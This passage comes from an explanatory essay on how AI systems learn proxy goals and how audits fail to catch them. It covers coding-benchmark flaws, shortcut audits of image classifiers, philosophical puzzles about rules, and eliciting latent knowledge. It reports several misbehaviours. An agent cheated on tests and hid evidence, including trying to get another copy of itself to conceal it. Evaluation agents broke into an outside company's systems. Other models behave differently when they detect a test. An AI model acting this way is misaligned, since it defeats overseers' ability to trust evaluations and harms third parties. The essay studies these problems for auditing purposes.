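| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | |

METR normally counts attempts in which the model cheated as failures. This fairly records what the model did, but it may understate what the model could do, because a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to solve it. Counting these attempts as successes gives the model credit for work it never did. Leaving them out removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide. METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement.

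METR relied instead on other benchmark results from OpenAI and on the long-term trend, and judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly ahead of the best existing models at software and research tasks. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the post, though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

METR's results show that the model cheated often, but they don't show that it learned to cheat by being rewarded for passing tests. METR also believes that the wording of tasks and prompts can affect how often models cheat. Cheating can have consequences beyond a misleading score. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

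### When the coding test is wrong

A coding benchmark can also mislead when the model does nothing improper. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems from real software projects. A model reads a description of a fault and changes the code, and hidden tests check the change. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, OpenAI (2026) re-examined 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and 59.4% of the problems had serious flaws.

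The 59.4% rate applies only to the audited problems, which were chosen because o3 had difficulty solving them. The audit found flaws in 82 problems, or about 16% of the benchmark's 500. Most of the flaws made the tests too strict. Some tests required a detail that the description never mentioned, such as a function's name, and others checked for extra features, so a model could do what the description asked and still fail.

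A model could also pass such a test by remembering the original solution. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce details of the original fixes or problem descriptions for some tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the auditors had considered almost impossible. In one of them, its written reasoning mentioned an option from the software's later release notes. The hidden tests required that option, but the problem description didn't mention it. Memory is a shortcut here because it helps a model solve old problems but not new ones.

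OpenAI recommended switching to another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew that advice in July 2026. For *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, it screened all 731 public tasks and had both AI agents and engineers review the suspicious ones. The agent review, in which a researcher made the final decision, found 200 broken tasks (27.4%), and the engineers found 249 (34.1%). One person's audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, estimated that 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable.

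Overly strict tests lower a model's score by rejecting good code, while tests that check too little raise it by accepting unfinished code. The engineers thought insufficient checking was the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agent review.

The best models had reached 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro, which looks suspiciously high given the audit. A model that passed every sound task and every task with overly lenient tests would score about 75% by the engineers' count or 77% by the agents'. To reach 80.3%, a model must also have passed some tasks that the reviewers considered broken in other ways, perhaps by guessing an unstated requirement or remembering the original code. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some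 models copied existing solutions.

### Can a model misunderstand a task that it can describe?

A coding agent can usually explain that the user wants a working program, so one that games the tests may have understood the task and done something else. The best support for this reading in METR's post is concealment. METR lists hiding misbehaviour among GPT-5.6 Sol's tendencies, and the incidents OpenAI shared with METR included attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence. Concealment is hard to explain unless the model had some information about what people would object to.

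The other reading is that describing a task and being guided by it are separate abilities. A model may learn from text how to describe tasks and from rewards how to act, and training needn't connect the two. In the robot study, π0 received the instruction in every crossed trial, but the instruction had almost no influence on which way the robot went. A model's explanations can also be unreliable, since the text-only X-ray model gave fluent visual reasons for answers it had reached without any image. On this reading, a model that describes the task correctly has the information but may not act on it.

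Some cases may be ordinary misunderstandings. When a benchmark's description specifies one thing and its tests require another, an agent can't satisfy both, and it isn't obvious which it should treat as the task. Clearer wording should help in such cases. It is less likely to help when an agent breaks a rule stated plainly in the task, which METR's definition of cheating includes. If an agent cheats less after the instructions are clarified, that doesn't prove it had misunderstood them, because a plain prohibition might also restrain an agent that had understood all along.

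The skin classifier that responded to rulers doesn't raise this question. It could only output a diagnosis, so it couldn't describe its task, and nobody had told it in words that rulers didn't matter. Such a system can "misunderstand" its task only figuratively, and a sensible remedy is to train it on pictures in which rulers aren't linked to cancer.

A language model receives both an instruction and a reward, and the two can conflict. If the model can already describe the task but the reward still favours something else, explaining the task again won't help much. The second reading is enough to explain the results for the robots and the medical questions. GPT-5.6 Sol's concealment supports the first reading, at least in those incidents, though METR doesn't report asking the model what it thought its task was. Its answer would be limited evidence, because some models behave differently when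 they detect a test.

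## How well audits find a shortcut nobody has named

Researchers exposed most of the image faults by testing a cue they already suspected, such as surgical ink. Finding a shortcut that nobody has thought of is much harder. A hospital that buys a classifier usually has to do this, because the model comes with a good score but no list of suspected cues.

### What an auditor has to know beforehand

Splitting results by subgroup can confirm a suspected shortcut if somebody has recorded the cue, but the test set may contain too few examples that break the pattern. Delzer and Bender trained a network to find breast cancer in microscope images of tissue from two hospitals, each with a different colour cast. The colour matched the diagnosis in 98% of the images. The network was right about 198 of 200 held-out images, and its two mistakes were the only two images of one combination of hospital and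 diagnosis. On a larger test, where all four combinations were equally common, its accuracy was 55.3% overall and 9.2% for the worst combination. A developer who split the held-out results by hospital and diagnosis would have seen zero correct out of two for that one combination, which could easily be bad luck.

If nobody recorded the cue, software can look for clusters of images on which the model makes unusually many mistakes. Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups for Auditing Vision Model Bias* that this method can identify the images at risk without revealing what misled the model. The method also misses any shortcut that works on all the available images, because such a shortcut causes no mistakes.

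Altering the inputs gives stronger evidence about cause, but the auditor has to choose what to alter. A *counterfactual* generator reduces the guesswork. It is a second network that makes the smallest change to a picture that will change the classifier's answer, and a person then looks at what changed. Delzer and Bender give an example from a network trained to recognise smiles, using pictures in which they had planted a watermark that was usually bolder on smiling faces. In one altered picture the mouth stayed the same and the watermark became more solid, which pointed to the watermark although nobody had labelled it. The generator has to keep its pictures realistic, because the smallest change that flips an answer is often faint noise that reveals nothing about the cue.

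Heat maps don't need a label for the cue either. One method, layer-wise relevance propagation, starts with the network's output score and passes it back one layer at a time, giving each unit a share in proportion to what it contributed. If a unit has a share of 5 to pass back, and two units below it contributed 3 and 1, they get 3.75 and 1.25. Eventually every pixel has a share, and the shares add up to the original score. But somebody has to look at many maps, since some images don't contain the cue. A map also shows only where the evidence was. If it highlights the lungs, the network may be responding to disease there or to the brightness of the whole image.

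Auditors can also search a model's internal parts. Muhumuza and Kalenzi checked all 144 attention heads in an image network, which determine which parts of the image the network combines, and found the one that focuses on corner text. On the first X-ray they examined, this head put 34.6% of its attention on one small patch of text. They didn't need to label the text in advance.

However, the head was already present in a network trained on everyday photographs, before any training on X-rays. It can't have learned from X-rays that corner text predicts disease, and may simply detect small areas of high contrast. Disabling it in a diagnostic network hadn't shown whether that network used the text, and disabling two more heads as well didn't show this either. Disabling all three changed 9.8% of the diagnoses for images where the first head had focused on the corner, and 11.7% for the others.

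### Trials with a planted fault

It is hard to measure how well audits work on ordinary models, because nobody knows which shortcuts the auditors missed. Researchers can get around this by planting a fault and counting how many people find it.

In the best-known trial, described in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to distinguish huskies from wolves. They chose 20 training photographs so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 more photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom. People often retell this as an accident. Delzer and Bender, for instance, list it among popular examples of spurious correlations without mentioning that the flaw was intentional.

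Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken a machine learning course first saw ten of the classifier's answers. Eight were right, and the two mistakes were a husky on snow and a wolf without snow. The students then saw the same pictures with explanations from LIME, a method that changes parts of an input, records how the answer changes, and fits a simple formula to the results.

| Students (of 27) | Before the explanations | After |
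|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 | 3 |
| Named snow or the background as a possible cue | 12 | 25 |

Nearly half the students had suspected the background before they saw any explanation, probably because the two mistakes were so informative. The explanations seem to have helped the rest, but no control group looked at the pictures twice without explanations. Some students might have noticed the snow on a second look, or reconsidered because someone asked them the same questions again.

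Another experiment in the paper used a fault that nobody had planted. A standard collection of online posts about Christianity and atheism contains headers and authors' names that reveal the topic. A classifier trained on these posts correctly labeled 94.0% of the held-out posts but only 57.3% of web pages on the same subjects. A second classifier, trained after the researchers had removed many of the misleading words, scored 88.6% on the held-out posts and 69.0% on the web pages, so a developer who chose by held-out score would have picked the worse classifier.

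Ribeiro and colleagues then recruited people online who knew something about religion but weren't experts in machine learning. Each saw explanations of six posts, with at most six words highlighted in each, and the groups were good at picking the better classifier. This is closer to real discovery, because nobody had told them which words were suspicious. But their task was easier than most auditors' because they were comparing two classifiers, one of which the researchers had already cleaned up, and because an author's name obviously has nothing to do with theology.

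Adebayo and colleagues (2022) tested harder cases in *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They planted signals in image data and checked that their models relied on them. They evaluated heat maps, measures of sensitivity to particular concepts, and rankings of the training examples that most influenced an answer. None was effective when the user didn't know the signal in advance, especially when it was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Heat maps also sometimes made a model appear to rely on a signal it didn't use. We therefore can't infer much from the students' success with snow about cues that have no obvious shape or location.

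In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) ran a blind trial with a language model. They taught the model about supposed errors in reward models, the systems that score a chatbot's answers during training, and trained it to exploit some of them. The model also began to exploit others that training had never rewarded. Four teams had three days to investigate the model without knowing its objective. The three teams with access to its weights and training data all found the objective, using searches of the training data, unusual prompts and analysis of the model's internal features. The fourth team, which could only send the model prompts and read its answers, failed.

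With only four teams, the difference could partly reflect skill, but access is the more likely explanation. The buyer of a commercial product typically has about as much access as the fourth team. The training data also contained text about the errors the model had learned to exploit, which the other teams could find. When a shortcut arises by accident, the training data may contain no such text, as in the experiment where the right answer was always in position A.

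### Software that proposes suspects

An auditor can't look at thousands of heat maps, so researchers have tried to automate the first pass. Spectral Relevance Analysis, or SpRAy, groups similar heat maps. Ideally, each group corresponds to one strategy the network uses, so a person only has to examine a few examples from each.

Delzer and Bender tried SpRAy on nine versions of five image datasets and got usable labels for the cue in five of the nine. It was consistently accurate only on synthetic pictures of squares, where the cue was the brightness of the background. In one version of the smile data, it put 30 images in a rare group that had 10 true members, and only 6 of the 30 belonged there. Automatic grouping almost never worked, so the researchers drew most of the groups by hand after trying many settings. They knew which cue they were looking for and doubt that someone who didn't could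 get the same results.

Some of SpRAy's failures may have exposed real shortcuts that nobody had planned. In the tissue data, it picked out a few images with a black bar across them, all of which showed healthy tissue. In a test where the planted cue for blond hair was the person's sex, it grouped the pictures by background colour instead. But the researchers had no labels for the bars or background colours and didn't test how much the networks relied on them.

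Achara and colleagues also group heat maps, but their method requires a label for the suspected attribute. They train two more networks, one to predict the attribute and another to do the original task on data balanced for that attribute. They divide each image into a grid and rank the squares by importance for each network. If a square's rankings for the audited and attribute networks agree more than expected from the balanced network, they count that square towards the shortcut.

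On five image collections, including chest X-rays and skin lesions, this method found several recurring patterns within a single dataset, with different error rates. A single average map would have hidden these patterns. A square can score highly because both networks gave it unusually little importance, so a bright area on the map isn't necessarily where the cue is. The method can show that an attribute affects different images in different ways, but only if someone already suspects that attribute.

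In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026), Fel, Kowal and colleagues at Goodfire, an interpretability company, tried using a language model to look for shortcuts. They took the familiar problem of collapsed lungs and chest drains and made the two perfectly correlated in the training set, with 576 X-rays showing both and 576 showing neither. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that breaks another network's activity into many features, and kept the 120 features that best separated the two groups.

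Claude Opus 5.5 then scored each feature from 0 to 10. It gave 24 features a score of 8 or more when told to look for tubes and similar objects, and 38 when told to look more generally for cues that weren't evidence of a collapsed lung. Besides drains, the cues among the 38 included heart-monitor leads, text printed on the image and the image border. The researchers used the high-scoring features to estimate which part of the network's internal activity represented the cues, and trained the classifier not to rely on it.

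Of the four combinations of drain and disease, the uncorrected classifier was right for only 33.3% of patients in the one where it did worst. Training on balanced data raised this to 56.0%, and several of the corrections based on Claude's scores did as well or better. But 56.0% is barely better than guessing, and each combination had only 25 test patients, so one patient changes the accuracy by four percentage points.

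The process also depended more on human knowledge than the researchers' word for it, "autonomous", suggests. They used drain labels to balance the images from which they estimated the cues, and again to choose the best settings. Even the general instructions mentioned medical equipment. Still, the language model never saw a drain label, and a radiologist could check a list of 38 suspicious features in an afternoon. There is no evidence on how many real shortcuts such a list leaves out.

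### Correcting a known shortcut

Most correction methods also require the user to know the cue. Delzer and Bender compared five correction methods on small datasets with very few counterexamples. The last three columns give accuracy averaged over the four combinations of cue and label. In the ovarian follicle images, the task was to judge maturity, and the natural shortcut was size.

| Method | What it does | Needs cue labels? | Smiles | Tissue | Follicles |
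|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | | | 51.3% | 55.3% | 72.5% |
| Deep Feature Reweighting | Retrains the last layer on equal numbers from each combination | Yes | 57.5% | 63.2% | 82.7% |
| Group DRO | Gives extra weight to the combinations with the largest errors | Yes | 56.3% | 72.6% | 79.2% |
| P-ClArC | Removes the cue from the network's internal activity | Yes | 65.9% | 72.1% | 76.6% |
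| RR-ClArC | Penalises the network for being sensitive to the cue | Yes | 68.7% | 81.3% | 79.8% |
| Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation | Adds altered pictures with corrected labels | No | 79.6% | 78.7% | 83.9% |

The last method had the best results overall, but it needs an expert to judge each altered picture. The researchers replaced the expert with a network trained on balanced data, but a real auditor wouldn't have such a network. They made four altered pictures for each original, so a human expert would have to check 4,000 pictures for a dataset of 1,000 images. The method also failed to improve accuracy on a version of the tissue data with only one rare combination, leaving it at 75.4%, while retraining the last layer raised it to 81.8%.

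When the cue is known and labelled, a simple remedy can work well. Müller and Berens trained networks to detect fluid around the lungs on X-rays where the patient's sex matched the diagnosis 95% of the time, then reversed the link in the test images. The uncorrected network had an AUC of 0.46, slightly worse than chance. Repeating the rare combinations of sex and diagnosis during training raised it to 0.84. Adding *disentanglement*, which separates the network's information about disease from its information about sex, gave 0.85.

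The two corrected networks differed internally, despite the apparent lack of improvement. With rebalancing alone, a simple classifier could identify the patient's sex 67% of the time from the part of the network meant for disease. Adding disentanglement reduced this to 54%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. On eye scans with an artificial cue, the combination also raised the AUC in the reversed test from 0.90 to 0.98. An AUC can therefore fail to reflect a difference that matters when the data change in another way.

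### When removing one shortcut exposes another

Müller and Berens warn that controlling one cue doesn't rule out others, and a model may shift to a different one. The small linear model used earlier shows how an audit can miss a shortcut. Suppose every training input is (y, 3y, 2y), where the first number is the real feature and the other two are shortcuts. The smallest weights that give a margin of 1 are (1/14, 3/14, 2/14). If the second shortcut changes sign, the score for y = +1 is (1 + 9 − 4)/14, or about 0.43. The score is still positive, so the answer is right and an auditor who tests only this shortcut would find nothing wrong.

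If developers now remove the first shortcut and retrain the model, the inputs become (y, 2y) and the smallest weights become (0.2, 0.4). When the remaining shortcut changes sign, the score is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, and the model gets the answer wrong. The correction has made the model more vulnerable to a cue whose test it had already passed. Developers therefore need to repeat the whole audit after each correction.

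The evidence from real networks is less direct. Nauta's retrained skin classifier may have used another cue from the photographs with coloured patches, but the results don't prove that it did. Fel and colleagues got better results when they removed eight related directions from the chest X-ray network's decisions instead of one. They suggest that drains may vary in position and angle, or that several cues were available to the network.

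A correction can also make the same shortcut harder to find. Fel and colleagues used an existing method on the bird pictures with misleading backgrounds to erase the background information from a middle layer of the network. A newly trained linear detector could then barely detect the background at that layer, with an AUC of 0.59. A more flexible detector still had an AUC above 0.98, and two layers later linear detectors could detect the background again. An auditor who relied on a linear detector at the middle layer would have wrongly concluded that the background information was gone.

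### Monitoring after deployment

Monitoring a model in use can catch some faults that its auditors missed, because the model receives inputs they never thought of. The inputs and the model's answers are available immediately, even when the true outcomes aren't. The invented ruler rule had 90% sensitivity and specificity on the held-out test, so staff would expect it to flag about 18% of patients at a clinic where 10% have cancer. Instead, it would flag nobody at the clinic without rulers and everybody at the one that always uses them. Staff could notice either problem in the first week without any biopsy results.

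Software can also compare incoming images with the training images and raise an alarm when they differ. Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024) tested this approach in a simulation of medical AI monitoring. An alarm shows that something has changed, but the change may be harmless. When nothing changes, the software raises no alarm, even if the network relies on a shortcut. For example, a network that finds collapsed lungs by looking for chest drains will keep flagging the same share of patients as long as the hospital's mix of treated and untreated patients stays the same.

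Catching that fault requires true diagnoses for the lesions that the model clears, but doctors usually biopsy only the ones it flags. The clinic therefore soon learns how many alarms were false, but it may not discover a missed cancer for months or years.

One remedy is to examine a random sample of the cleared patients as thoroughly as the flagged ones. At the clinic without rulers, where 10% of the cleared patients have cancer, a sample of 50 has a 0.5% chance of containing no cancers. Finding smaller faults takes much larger samples. In the invented chest-drain example, the network cleared 8,485 patients, of whom 160 had a collapsed lung. A sample of 50 would contain about one of them on average, and nobody could infer from one missed case that drains were the problem.

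Auditors can never observe some outcomes, such as how the asthmatics with pneumonia would have done at home. An outcome can also be available on time but measure the wrong thing. For example, the health score would have kept passing yearly checks against actual spending.

Users sometimes notice a fault before any monitoring system does, as they did within days of the sycophantic GPT-4o update, when they could see the flattery in the answers. But a patient whose scan has been wrongly cleared cannot tell from the result that it is wrong.

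## Whether behaviour can show which goal a system learned

A system that passes every audit may have learned the intended task, or it may have learned a proxy target that the audits did not distinguish from that task. More tests can rule out other proxies, but according to several arguments, some much older than machine learning, no finite set of tests can rule out all of them.

### Counting the rules that pass

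Suppose a system must answer yes or no to each ten-bit input. There are 1,024 possible inputs, so a rule for the task is a list of 1,024 answers. Testers try 1,000 of the inputs, and the system gives the intended answer to all of them. The other 24 answers could each be yes or no, so 2^24 (16,777,216) rules agree with everything the testers have seen, and only one of those is the intended rule.

On any untested input, half of the rules that fit the 1,000 correct answers give yes and half give no. If every rule had been equally likely at the start, those 1,000 answers would give no information about the next answer.

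Even the worst of the remaining rules is right for 97.7% of all inputs, because so few inputs are untested. The same number of tests gives no such assurance for larger inputs. With 40-bit inputs, 1,000 tests cover less than one input in a billion, and a small photograph has far more than 40 bits.

### What a run of passes proves

Testers can learn much more about how often a system fails than about which rule it follows. Suppose the system passes n test cases drawn independently and at random from those it will meet in use. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of passing them all is (1 − p)^n, which drops to 5% when p is about 3/n (the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3). Testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. For 1,000 passes the limit is about 0.3%, however many rules still fit the results.

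The bound covers only cases drawn in the same way as the tests. The toy network that told stars from moons by their position could have classified a million held-out pictures correctly, which gives a bound of three in a million, and still done no better than chance once the shapes moved.

The bound is also much weaker for small groups. If 2% of the test patients have an untreated collapsed lung, 1,000 tests include about 20 of them, and even if the model passes all 20, its failure rate in that group could be as high as about 14%. If developers fix a model after each failure and retest it on the same cases, the bound no longer holds, because they have fitted the model to those cases.

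### Grue emeralds

The American philosopher Nelson Goodman found a similar difficulty in ordinary scientific reasoning. He defined an object as *grue* if it is examined before some future time t and is green, or is not examined before t and is blue. Every emerald examined so far has been both green and grue. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014) explains, the same observations then support both the prediction that the first emerald examined after t will be green and the prediction that it will be grue, which means blue.

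Goodman argued that we can't reject "grue" just because its definition mentions a time, since whether a word's definition needs a time depends on the language. Let *bleen* mean blue if examined before t and otherwise green. People whose basic words were "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as grue if examined before t and otherwise bleen. The two languages are symmetrical, so nothing in their grammar or meanings marks "green" as the natural word.

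Goodman's solution was *entrenchment*. People prefer "green" because they have used it in many past predictions and have hardly ever used "grue". This describes human practice well, but it doesn't help much in predicting what a network will do. Position and shape fitted the stars and moons equally well, but people think of shape first because they usually sort such things by shape. An untrained network has no such history. Language models may be a partial exception, since they could pick up human ways of classifying things from the human writing they learn from.

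### Addition or quaddition

In 1982, the philosopher Saul Kripke drew a more radical problem from the work of Ludwig Wittgenstein. Suppose someone who has never added numbers as large as 57 works out that 68 + 57 is 125. A sceptic objects that this person has always meant *quaddition* by "plus". Quaddition gives the same result as addition when both numbers are below 57 and 5 otherwise, so the sceptic says the answer should have been 5. All the person's earlier sums fit both operations.

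Goodman's puzzle is about which prediction the evidence supports. Kripke's sceptic grants that the person knows every fact about their own past behaviour and mind, and asks which of those facts makes it true that they meant addition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) discusses the candidates that Kripke rejects on the sceptic's behalf, including a general rule in the person's head (which could itself have a deviant interpretation), the simplicity of addition, the workings of a machine, and the person's disposition to give the sum. Kripke himself called the conclusion that nobody means anything "insane and intolerable".

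The disposition view is closest to how an engineer might think, because it identifies the rule with the answers a system would give, including to questions nobody has asked. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* lists finitude and systematic errors among the view's problems. People can only handle numbers up to some size, and quaddition could differ from addition beyond that. If a child regularly forgets to carry, the view also implies that she means some other operation and performs it perfectly. Paul Boghossian, in *The Rule-Following Considerations*, treats Kripke's rejection of the disposition view as much more controversial than his claim that past use isn't enough.

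A trained network's weights determine its output for any input, apart from any randomness its developers add. So there is a fact about whether it would answer 125 or 5 when asked for 68 + 57, even if nobody has checked, and engineers can look for it without answering Kripke's sceptic. The child who forgets to carry is a harder case, because her answers alone don't show whether she is adding badly or doing something else well. The same difficulty arises with a classifier that responds to rulers.

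### Working back from conduct to reward

*Inverse reinforcement learning* is the attempt to recover an agent's reward from its behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), worked out which rewards would make an observed policy optimal. In every state, the agent's action must lead to at least as much expected future reward as any alternative. Many rewards satisfy this condition, including a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every action equally good. An agent that always runs right in a video game could be optimal for a reward at the end of the level or for a reward for each step to the right. Ng and Russell therefore added criteria for choosing among the candidate rewards, such as favouring those under which the observed actions beat the alternatives by a wide margin.

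A basic method of inferring an agent's goal from its behaviour assumes that the agent makes no mistakes. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann asked whether an observer could work out an agent's goal and its mistakes together. They divide an agent into a reward and a *planner*, which turns the reward into a policy. The observer sees only the policy, and many combinations of reward and planner produce the same policy. For example, an agent that runs past a coin might be pursuing the coin badly or pursuing some other goal well.

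| Reward | Planner |
|---|---|
| For reaching the right-hand end | Always chooses the best action |
| For staying away from the right-hand end | Always chooses the worst action |
| None | Runs right, whatever the reward |
| For getting the coin | Heads for the place where coins used to be |

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that choosing the planner and reward with the shortest combined description doesn't reliably identify the goal. Every pair that fits the behaviour contains enough information to produce the policy, so none can be much simpler than the policy itself. A planner that ignores the reward and follows a fixed policy needs only that policy and a few extra instructions, so it is always close to the simplest. Reversing both the reward and the planner gives the same policy and adds almost nothing to the description. A realistic account of someone's goals and weaknesses will probably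 be longer than these alternatives.

Behaviour alone can't show what counts as a mistake, so observers have to assume it. Langosco and colleagues make such assumptions in their test for competent failure, which averages over collections of rewards and devices that they chose.

For an observer who knows the complete policy, all four descriptions in the table predict the same behaviour, but their predictions can differ when the system changes. If developers replace the agent's planner with one that always chooses the best action, the first description predicts the same behaviour as before, while the last predicts that the agent will start collecting coins.

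### When a system can detect a test

A system might also behave differently when somebody is testing it. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (Santos-Grueiro, preprint, February 2026) examines what tests can establish in that case.

The preprint defines an *evaluation regime*, E, as a procedure that lets evaluators observe a finite subset, H_E, of all possible interactions, H. An *alignment hypothesis*, θ, specifies how the system would behave in every possible interaction through a policy, π_θ(a | h, z), which gives the probability of action a given the interaction so far, h, and any other information, z. A system is *evaluation-aware* if its policy depends on a signal that carries information about the test. A difference in prompt format would be enough, even if the system didn't recognise the test. A hypothesis is *verifiable* if no other hypothesis gives the same probabilities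 for everything the evaluators could observe.

The theorem makes three assumptions:

1. Evaluators observe behaviour only on H_E, which is finite and smaller than H.
2. The possible hypotheses include some whose policies depend on z.
3. Two different hypotheses, θ and θ′, lead to the same behaviour on H_E and different behaviour elsewhere.

No test within E can therefore distinguish θ from θ′. A pass shows only that the system is one of the systems that behave this way in the test.

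Most of the theorem is true by definition, because the third assumption is that two systems exist that behave identically in the test, and the conclusion is that the test can't tell them apart. The proof doesn't need the second assumption, so the result also holds for systems that can't detect tests. Santos-Grueiro says the theorem is not intended as a universal impossibility result.

A system that can detect tests is harder to evaluate. In an extended version of the ten-bit example, each input has an eleventh bit that is always 1 during tests and 0 in use. Testers can check all 1,024 of the original inputs and find every answer correct, but 2^1,024 rules still fit the results, because any set of answers is possible when the last bit is 0. The 3/n bound also no longer applies to use, because every case in use differs from every test.

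The preprint also limits how far behaviour can differ between tests and use, with the bound

V ≤ √(2I).

Here V is the largest difference between tests and use in the probability of any action or set of actions, and I measures how much the system's observations reveal about whether it is in a test. If tests and use are equally likely, I ranges from 0, when the observations reveal nothing, to about 0.69, when they show with certainty which one the system is in. When I is 0.02, no action can be more than 20 percentage points more likely in use than in tests. When I is 0.5 or above, the bound allows any difference. The bound gives evaluators a reason to make tests resemble real use, but I would be difficult to measure for a language model because almost any feature of a conversation might help reveal whether it is a test.

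Santos-Grueiro uses simulated agents that cross a grid containing lava to illustrate the problem. One agent avoids the lava everywhere, and the other reliably does so only when it sees guardrails, which were present in every test. In 100,000 test runs, the first failed 0.009% of the time and the second 0.008%. When guardrails were missing half the time, the first failed in 0.024% of runs and the second in 48.4%. Santos-Grueiro also trained a small language model to behave differently depending on whether its instructions indicated an evaluation. Both examples show that such systems are possible, but not how often ordinary training produces them.

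### Learners don't choose among all rules equally

The counting argument weights 16,777,216 rules equally, which no practical learner does. Few people would worry that a network had learned to diagnose pneumonia correctly on all but 24 arbitrary X-rays. If a learner halved a rule's weight for every extra bit needed to describe it, an intended rule of 20 bits would outweigh any single 30-bit rival by 1,024 to 1.

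This is a good reply to worries about arbitrary exceptions, and without some such preference no system could learn from examples. But it doesn't help when the proxy is easier to learn than the intended task, because the preference then favours the proxy. Also, as Goodman argued about language, a rule's length depends on which terms are basic, and a network's basic terms may not match ours.

Santos-Grueiro responds that his demonstration needed only ordinary training on a small dataset, so a preference for simplicity doesn't reliably exclude systems that behave differently in tests. But he trained the model on examples of that difference. This shows that a model can learn it when training rewards it, which is a much weaker result than showing that a model would learn it without being trained to. Real training might reward something similar by accident, for instance if graders penalise only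 the misconduct they notice, but experiments are needed to find out how often that happens.

### Tests that separate named rivals

Testers rarely need to rule out every conceivable rule. If they can name two candidate rules and find an input for which the rules predict different answers, one test is enough to show which rule a consistent system follows. Langosco and colleagues used a permeable wall in this way to separate "head for the wall" from "move right". Testers can also narrow a long list by choosing questions to which half the remaining rules predict a yes and half a no. Each answer then eliminates half the rules, so 20 such questions can reduce a million candidates to one.

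Behavioural tests can identify the goal a system learned only if that goal is on the testers' list of candidates. When an agent trained to find yellow lines chose a yellow gem over a red line, the result was evidence against "go for lines" but was consistent with both "go for yellow things" and "go for bright things". Testers can add brightness to the list and test again, but they cannot know when the list is complete.

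The method also can't distinguish a system that does the task from one that does it only when tested, if the system can recognise every test. Evaluators can try to remove the signs of a test, or they can check a random sample of the system's work in real use. With random sampling, the 3/n bound applies again, as long as the system can't tell which work they will check and the conditions of use don't change. The drawback of sampling is that any failures they find will have happened in real use.

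### Evidence from inside the system

Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu (2025), in *Interpretability as Alignment*, argue that governing the most advanced AI systems requires ways to verify their internal alignment as well as their behaviour. Santos-Grueiro also recommends examining systems internally. If two systems act identically in a test but their internal activity differs systematically, evaluators who can measure that activity can tell them apart.

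An internal difference between two systems isn't enough to show which has the right goal, because two networks trained with different random seeds will differ internally even if both do the intended task. Evaluators need to know which differences correspond to which goal, and Santos-Grueiro describes this as an open problem. They also need to know whether the system uses the difference they found, which they can test by altering the internal activity and observing whether the behaviour changes. Like any other test, this can cover only finitely many cases, but it may distinguish possible goals that no prompt would distinguish.

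In principle, a model's weights determine its answer to every untested input. In the ten-bit example, anyone with the weights could immediately compute the 24 missing answers. A large model has far too many possible inputs for anyone to compute every answer, so evaluators have to rely on a simplified account of what the weights do. That account can be wrong in the cases they haven't checked.

### Eliciting what a model knows

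Another proposal is to train a model to report the information it has learned. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine a model that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show, and a planning program that uses the model to find actions whose predicted results look good. Some of those actions might tamper with the cameras, so that the pictures look good whatever is really happening. The model may contain the information that the cameras are unreliable, because predicting the pictures requires it. The problem is how to train the model to report that information.

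Their main example is a vault that protects a diamond. They consider training a *reporter*, an extra component that reads the model's internal activity and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People provide the right answers in cases they can judge, and training adjusts the reporter to give the same answers.

The main difficulty is that at least two kinds of reporter would fit those answers. A *direct translator* reports what the model's internal activity indicates about the diamond. A *human simulator* predicts what a person watching the camera would believe and reports that.

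| Situation | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond present, camera working | Yes | Yes |
| Diamond visibly gone | No | No |
| Diamond stolen, camera shows a fake picture of it | No | Yes |

The two reporters give different answers only in the last situation, which people can't label correctly. If such cases get into the training data, people will label them "yes", and training will favour the human simulator. Approval is the proxy label here, much as it was when users rated a chatbot's answers.

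Christiano and colleagues consider several remedies and describe how each could fail. Some penalise reporters for being complicated or slow, in the hope that translating is easier than simulating a person. But translating might be more complicated if the model represents the world in very different terms from people. They wanted a method that would work even in the worst case, so they rejected any that could fail. Some of the rejected methods might still work on actual models.

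Even a partial solution to eliciting what a model knows could be valuable. In the abstract of a talk that Adrian Gerlach posted, Christiano says that eliciting knowledge only in "straightforward" cases, where there is little doubt what the model knows or how to describe it, would go much of the way towards safe deployment. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, an introduction to the problem by the research group EleutherAI, warns that people can't be sure of recovering knowledge that a system has and they lack. A perfect direct translator would report what the model knows about the diamond, but people would still need to find out what that knowledge leads the model to do.

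### What "understanding the goal" could mean

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "understand", which can refer to quite different things.

| Possible meaning | Relevant evidence | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| It can describe the task | Its answers to questions | It may act on something else |
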